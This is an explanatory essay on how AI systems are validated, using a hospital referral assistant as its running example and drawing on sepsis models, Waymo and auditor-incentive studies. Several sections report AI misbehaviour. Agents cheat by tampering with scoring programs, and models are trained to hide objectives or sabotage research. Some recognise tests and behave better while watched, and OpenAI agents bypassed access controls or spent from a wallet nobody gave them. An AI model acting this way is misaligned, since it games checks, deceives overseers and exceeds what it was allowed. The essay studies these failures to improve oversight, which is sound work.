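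An error in p(x) is harder to notice because it wouldn't show up in the test results. If second-language letters are twice as common as the validator thinks, their contribution is twice as large as estimated. Nobody knows p(x) for individual letters, so a hospital will usually have to weight a few groups that it can count instead.

Traffic is easier to model because researchers can record how people drive. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around a self-driving car and used importance weights to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the training left out uneventful driving and kept moments such as another driver running a red light. The team then drove a real car among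 virtual vehicles on test tracks and reported that testing went 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

A speed-up of that size would cut the number of fatality-free miles that Kalra and Paddock called for from 275 million to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the weights come from a model of human driving. If drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will include only half of the resulting crashes.

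### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

The board would want to know whether some failures, such as a summary that includes another patient's diagnosis, will happen even once in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting such failures from a test that is much smaller than the expected use and in which none may have occurred.

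They start by estimating how likely each input is to cause the failure, which they call its elicitation probability. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of inputs increases. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests a pattern for many kinds of data. If each probability p becomes a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

then, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

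Suppose the validator runs each of 1,000 letters many times. The worst letter has a 5 per cent chance of producing the failure, and the tenth worst has a 1 per cent chance. Drawing the line through only these two points keeps the arithmetic short. From the top 1 per cent of letters to the top 0.1 per cent, −ln p falls from 4.6 to 3.0, or to about 65 per cent of its value. Each further tenfold increase in letters should reduce it by the same proportion. The worst of 10,000 letters would then have about a 14 per cent chance of producing the failure, and the worst of 100,000 about 28 per cent.

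Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. For most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate that without generating many answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

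Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. These misses involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was always below 2 percentage points. The forecasts were too low, and so would give a board false reassurance, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

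A smaller experiment generated at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key word from the instructions, which is closer to what a validator would do. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. This fails if attackers adapt or a new clinic starts referring patients. The method also assumes that the ten worst inputs in the test resemble the worst ones in use. A random sample of 1,000 urgent letters has a 14 per cent chance of containing none dictated in a second language. The line would then be based only on other letters and would not reflect the problem. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets can miss the extremes. They checked forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test size, so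 using the method for billions of queries assumes that the line stays straight.

More recent work tries to estimate very small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Parulekar and Liu note that importance sampling often finds no failing input in this range, and so returns an estimate of zero. Their alternative splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in a million could be split into six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. At each step, the method keeps the cases closest to failure and generates variations on them.

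Parulekar and Liu's method was usually more accurate than the best existing one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A hospital worried about missed cancers might prefer that bias. The choice is still mostly theoretical, because Parulekar and Liu tested only language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated only the probability that a model would choose one particular next word or word fragment. Their method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which few suppliers would give a hospital.

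### What scores on fixed scenarios can support

The figures in Gray Swan's tracker are failure rates in tests, not in use. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. The score is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

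Both models faced the same scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated so much more often that the gap supports a comparison. Smaller gaps are less certain, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 per cent has an interval of 1.2 to 7.8. The ranking also applies only to cheating. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read.

A buyer can't work out from the scores how often an agent will cheat at work, because each scenario counts equally however common it is. An agent that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8 per cent. In use, it would cheat on 0.1 per cent of tasks if tasks like those two made up 1 in 1,000 of the buyer's work, and on 50 per cent if they made up half.

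Other studies show how much cheating depends on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents working in teams. Among agents who could see no earlier work by teammates, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In large networks, only 2 per cent of agents cheated if none of their neighbours had. To predict how often agents will cheat in use, a validator would need to know how often they see one another cheat.

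The measured failure rate also depends on the choice of tasks and instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts at a set of hacking exercises, while an earlier study had found it in 3.4 per cent of successes. Strict warnings reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

Sometimes the disagreement is over what counts as cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess test of "your ability" in which GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition saying that the decisions must come from the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of 5 games.

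Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it may rank some of its own customers. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. According to Faisal, it publishes results separately for each of the 11 environments where the cheating scenarios take place. A buyer that knows what its agents spend their time on could weight those results to match, as the hospital weights groups of letters. But the buyer would have to guess how closely the tests resemble its own work, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

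## Controlled experiments on auditors

When an auditor finds nothing wrong, the system may be sound or the auditor may have missed a fault. In an ordinary audit, people can seldom tell which, because nobody knows what faults the system has. Researchers can test whether auditors catch a known fault by planting one and giving the system to auditors who don't know what it is.

### Auditing games

Researchers call such an exercise an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.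 Even if they had been a random sample of auditors, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI auditors, which can start fresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

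Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets by training 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to confess. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the model's behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised the figure to 58.0 per cent.

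### What access to the model adds

Some of the tools let the agent read or alter the target model's internal activity, which requires access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of targets. They made almost no difference on another group, and they lowered the rate by 3 or 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

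In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 14 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in plain language. But with two of the better prompting tools, which need no access to the model's internals, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

The agent often failed to benefit from a tool that supplied good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, the agent didn't use it. With other tools, it followed false leads. Sometimes it misread evidence that revealed the answer, as when a summary described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic and the agent mistook this for flattery. Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, so newer agents may do better, but a buyer should still ask what an auditor did with its access as well as how much it had. For models that deliberately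 underperform, Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors without access to the models' internals failed to identify them.

None of these tools let the agent search the training data. Such a search would probably have made the game too easy, since half the models had learned their behaviour from documents that explicitly described it. Training data seldom contains such descriptions of natural faults, so access to it is likely to help less in finding them.

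### Detection and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a problem to find, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. Two other experiments in 2026 included sound cases.

In the first experiment, from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher audited five versions of a Claude model. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it. The researcher had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool, and classified all five correctly. The researcher was more than 97 per cent sure that each of the three was a saboteur, and put the chance of sabotage below 50 per cent for each of the other two.

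Petri's summary reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained plain evidence against the other two, but averaging over many transcripts hid it, partly because the harmless models also behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A validator who reports only averages could miss such evidence.

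The second experiment was much harder for the auditors. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten AI safety projects honestly and produce twelve corrupted versions with misleading conclusions. Twenty-five people completed 104 audits, each of a single project. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, a full record of the research, AI assistance and the means to rerun experiments. They knew that about half the projects were corrupted.

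Each auditor estimated the probability that the project was corrupt. If an estimate of 54 per cent or more counts as an accusation, the auditors caught 51 per cent of the corrupt projects and wrongly accused 31 per cent of the honest ones. With the cut-off at 30 per cent, they caught 82 per cent and wrongly accused 73 per cent. A corrupt project got a higher estimate than an honest one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The interval around the 59 per cent figure is 37 to 77 per cent.

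False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. If 10 projects in 1,000 were corrupt, these auditors would flag about 5 of the 10 at the higher cut-off, along with about 307 of the 990 honest projects. Fewer than 2 in 100 flagged projects would be corrupt.

The auditors were even worse at explaining what was wrong. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17 per cent of opportunities and missed it entirely in 74 per cent. In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none found the other two.

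Shenoy and colleagues also tested AI auditors, which couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws and GPT-6 Astra 26 per cent, although their lead over people could be due to chance. The flaws found by people and models only partly overlapped, which is a reason to use both. But 13 of the 33 flaws were not fully identified by any auditor, human or AI.

One person, who knew the honest result in advance, created all the flaws. Shenoy and colleagues also think auditors with more experience of safety research might do significantly better. Still, the gap between the two experiments is large. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs sometimes stated their aims or deleted safety checks, while Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had to tell deliberate flaws from honest mistakes, so a validator who reliably catches blatant faults may still miss many subtle ones.

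### When the model recognises the test

An auditor can't find a fault that stays hidden during the audit, so it matters whether models can tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each was a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 per cent of the time. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so current models may well score higher.

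These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly, which nobody has checked. They didn't measure whether models act on their suspicions.

There is some evidence that at least one model behaves better when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The model then mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Counting such mentions probably understates how often models suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview second-hand and reports that the model suspected a test without saying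 so in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

Some evaluators have responded by withholding results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness alongside the result. That seems more useful, because readers can then decide how much to discount a good score.

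Other evaluators try to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this method has a weakness, because how real a conversation looks depends partly on which model wrote the earlier replies. The effect persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages. They advise using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested.

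The referral assistant is easier to test realistically, because each letter is a separate task with no earlier replies. During a pilot, the validator could rerun letters that the assistant has already labelled in live use and compare the new labels with the hospital's records. If 2 per cent of labels normally change on a rerun but 6 per cent change in the test set-up, something about the test is affecting the results. The cause might be the assistant's awareness of being tested or just a different setting, but either would make the test a poor guide to live use.

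### Auditors with a reason to look away

The auditors in these games had every reason to find the fault, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied auditors who often had a reason not to. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

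The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

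Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, compared with 59 per cent in back-checks. Auditors also tended to report readings just below the limit, which would attract little attention.

| Rules | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
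| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, common pool and back-checks | 39% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so recruiting more honest firms can't fully explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity,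 mostly for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately. The two-year experiment was also too short to show whether back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

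### What carries over to AI

The same incentive problem arises wherever a developer chooses and pays its own assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose changes for AI that resemble parts of the Gujarat package, including urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that such changes can make auditors more honest, but much weaker evidence that they would make AI audits accurate. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, whereas the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study missed most of the flaws even though they had no client to please.

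Pollution also has an agreed measure, so a back-checker can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and expect roughly the same reading. Two honest validators of a language model, however, could choose different tests and get very different failure rates. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might both choose the obvious tests and miss the same faults.

Back-checks should work best for narrow claims. For the referral assistant, a second team could retest a random fifth of the letters, using the same software version and written rule for urgency. An open-ended search for failures has no single result to repeat, but whoever pays for it could plant faults in a copy of the system and count how many the validator finds. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector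 reports it.

The number of planted faults a validator finds would not show what share of *natural* faults it finds. Planted faults may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly legible part of a model, while a natural fault may be more diffuse. Planted faults may also be harder to find, because someone has deliberately trained the model not to confess or chosen flaws that auditors are likely to miss. They are more useful for comparing validators on the same task, though even a ranking may not hold for other kinds of fault. In AuditBench, some tools that helped on one group of models made the auditor worse on another.

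## Evidence from systems in use

Hospitals and cities have used some AI systems for years, so outsiders can compare the results with the developers' claims. Records of this use contain natural faults and real operating conditions, which an experiment with planted faults can't supply. The records are harder to interpret than experiments, though, because people act on a system's output and so change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it.

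### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a hospital stay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according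 to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. It still raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

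Epic disputed the result. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's reply that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would normally do first. Epic also said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

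The objection about tuning is reasonable, since the study couldn't show how well a tuned model would do. But the threshold objection is weak, because AUC takes every threshold into account and a different choice would have left the 0.63 unchanged. A higher threshold could only have increased the share of cases missed.

Epic and the researchers both cited the same 183 patients, whom the model had flagged and whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time. Epic presented them as patients hospitals might otherwise have missed. The researchers pointed out that they were only 7 per cent of the sepsis cases. The model had flagged 6,971 stays, so about 1 flagged stay in 38 offered a chance to treat someone sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and what else the nurses would have been doing.

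A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults measured how well the model identified sepsis before doctors suspected it. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87 per cent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The figure fell to 62 per cent using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53 per cent, little better than guessing, using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors request when they suspect a serious infection. The model had apparently been relying on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

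### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time outsiders broadly confirmed the developer's claim. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores produced before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

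When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold score ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't give reliable scores in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were included, the model would have given advance warning of about 42 per cent of cases.

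*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a *silent trial* of the new version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group. The model scored patients in real time, but clinicians never saw the scores. Among 198,494 visits, AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. The number of sepsis cases also varied with the definition, from 2,366 to 5,832. A supplier could therefore choose the definition that gives the highest AUC and still be following an accepted standard.

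Easy cases also raised the overall AUC. About two-thirds of the visits were to emergency departments and ended with the patient going home, and sepsis was very rare among those patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, AUC under the middle definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits. Thousands of plainly routine letters could raise the referral assistant's overall score in the same way, so its validator should report results for the doubtful letters separately.

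More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Medical imaging

Like Epic's model, many radiology algorithms do worse on data from elsewhere. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared how 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images performed on their developers' data and on outside data. More than 80 per cent did worse on outside data and 24 per cent did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. "Substantially" meant a drop of at least 0.10, for example from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.80.

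The outside datasets were usually smaller than the developers' own, so some of these changes are probably noise. Yu and colleagues also warn of publication bias. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results on outside data, the true share of algorithms that do worse is higher than the published share.

A newer review, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues' *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), found smaller losses, with a median drop in AUC of about 0.03. It included only six studies, too few to show that the field has improved. The largest drop in specificity, the share of healthy patients a system correctly clears, was 24 percentage points, from 94 to 70 per cent among older patients in a single study of neck fractures. Of the other three studies that reported specificity, one found a drop of 1 point and two found a rise.

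### Why results change

The simplest explanation is that the patients differ. The original Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Weighting the results by patient group can correct for some of these differences.

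Leaked cues are harder to spot. Suppose nurses used to stamp "URGENT" on some letters before scanning them. An assistant tested on these old scans could do well by reading the stamp, then fail on new letters that arrive without one. The validator should check that each test letter contains only what the assistant would have when sorting new letters.

Changes in practice can also make a system look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, and the patient can then become a recorded case that the model appears to have predicted. A patient whom both the model and the doctors missed may never be recorded as a case.

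Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version was introduced. The silent trial is somewhat reassuring, because its scores couldn't influence doctors and its AUC of 0.89 on a similar definition is within the range of AUCs at the four live sites.

Evaluating the referral assistant would raise the same problem. Patients with letters marked urgent see a specialist within days, so the hospital soon finds any cancers. Patients with letters marked routine may wait months, go elsewhere or die before anyone makes a diagnosis. If the hospital compared labels with diagnoses after six months, it would overstate the assistant's accuracy.

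### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best case for estimating failure rates from use, because crashes are recorded and one operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

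By June 2026 Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95 per cent figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
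| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Waymo's fleet has driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether its death rate alone is as low as that of human drivers.

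In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 per cent fewer than expected at the human crash rate (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the true reduction could be from about 59 to 75 per cent. IIHS also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

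### Disputes over the human comparison

Comparisons with human drivers have to account for unreported crashes. Companies must report even minor contacts with their cars, but about half of all human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. The federal road-safety agency estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent.

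Busy areas tend to have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, whereas IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there. The figures cover different outcomes and years, so they don't contradict each other, but a city official who saw only one could be misled.

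Critics can also object that the human average includes people who are drunk or exhausted, and people in old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in an insurance study over 25.3 million miles, injury claims for Waymo were 92 per cent lower than for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than for newer human-driven cars. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the gap. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers alone.

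A subtler problem is that driverless cars often carry no one who could be injured. In Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), about half of the driverless crashes on record happened with no passenger in the car. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars probably also explain part of Waymo's lower injury rate per mile. Airbag deployments should depend less on whether anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports an 82 per cent reduction in those as well.

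None of this evidence extends to companies that don't publish their mileage. It also doesn't cover all the conditions Waymo could operate in, since the human benchmark excludes freeways and the cities involved get little snow. The miles span years of software releases, so the average can't rule out that a recent release is worse than earlier ones.

### Monitoring after approval

A system's performance can decline after it passes validation, which engineers call *drift*. Dutta and colleagues calculated AUC for each week of their five-and-a-half-month trial and found no drift. The model stayed fixed throughout, so the trial couldn't show how an update would affect performance.

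A weekly AUC works for sepsis because the outcome is usually known within days. The referral assistant's worst mistakes may take months to be discovered, so the hospital needs earlier signals. It could start by counting the letters the assistant marks urgent. With 20,000 letters a month and 1,000 marked urgent, chance alone would seldom move the count by more than about 90. A bigger change means that the letters or the assistant have changed. But if the assistant began missing 20 urgent patients a month, twenty times the tolerance, the count would fall only to 980, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

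Rereading a random sample of routine letters isn't much better. An assistant whose miss rate is right at the tolerance leaves one urgent letter a month among about 19,000 routine ones. A clinician who rereads 500 of them has less than a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Even if the miss rate rose tenfold, the clinician would find a missed letter in only about one month in four. It would be more useful to reread the kinds of letters that earlier searches showed to be risky, and to rerun a fixed set of known urgent letters every week. The fixed set can reveal an unannounced update by the supplier, though not a new kind of letter.

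The hospital should decide beforehand what will trigger a new validation. Triggers should include a new model version, a different laboratory report format, a new group of referring clinics and a revised rule for urgency, because each changes the operating conditions for which the claim was made. The number of discovered misses can be another trigger. If the assistant's miss rate were exactly at the permitted limit, four or more misses would occur in about 2 per cent of months, so four in a month is a reasonable alarm level. An assistant with twice the permitted miss rate would reach that level in about one month in seven. This rule works only if the hospital learns of the misses, and by the time it does, the supplier may have replaced the version that made them.

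The hospital can run a new version silently beside the old one before switching. Wong and colleagues did the reverse, letting the original sepsis model keep scoring patients in the background after its replacement went live. They would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Patient care would also complicate a silent trial of the referral assistant, because someone ought to look at the letter if the assistant flags a patient whom the nurses marked routine. A clinician outside the sorting team could do so and record each intervention, so that the validator can allow for it.

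### What incident records can show

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents ignored instructions or did things nobody had authorised. In one case, which the company rated critical, an internal model got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model under test paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it.

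Such cases can refute a claim that something never happens and show how controls failed. In the hospital-beds case, the automated grader of the model's research task didn't consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. Cases can also show how long detection takes. The latest four incidents all happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three only in August or September. A validator can turn each case into a test, for example by leaving a wallet where an agent will find it.

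The records can't show how often agents misbehave because they don't include a total to compare against, such as the number of agent runs. The number of incidents is also uncertain. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* and citing Axios, puts the number of episodes under examination at OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of thousands.

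Incident counts are no more reliable for identifying trends or comparing companies. Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June. Agents may have misbehaved more then, or OpenAI may have run more agents or searched those months' logs more thoroughly. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

The same caution applies to the hospital's complaints log. Suppose it lists three missed urgent patients in six months, out of 6,000 urgent referrals. If the log is complete, the miss rate is 1 in 2,000, which is half the tolerance. If only one miss in five leads to a complaint, the rate is 1 in 400, which is two and a half times the tolerance.

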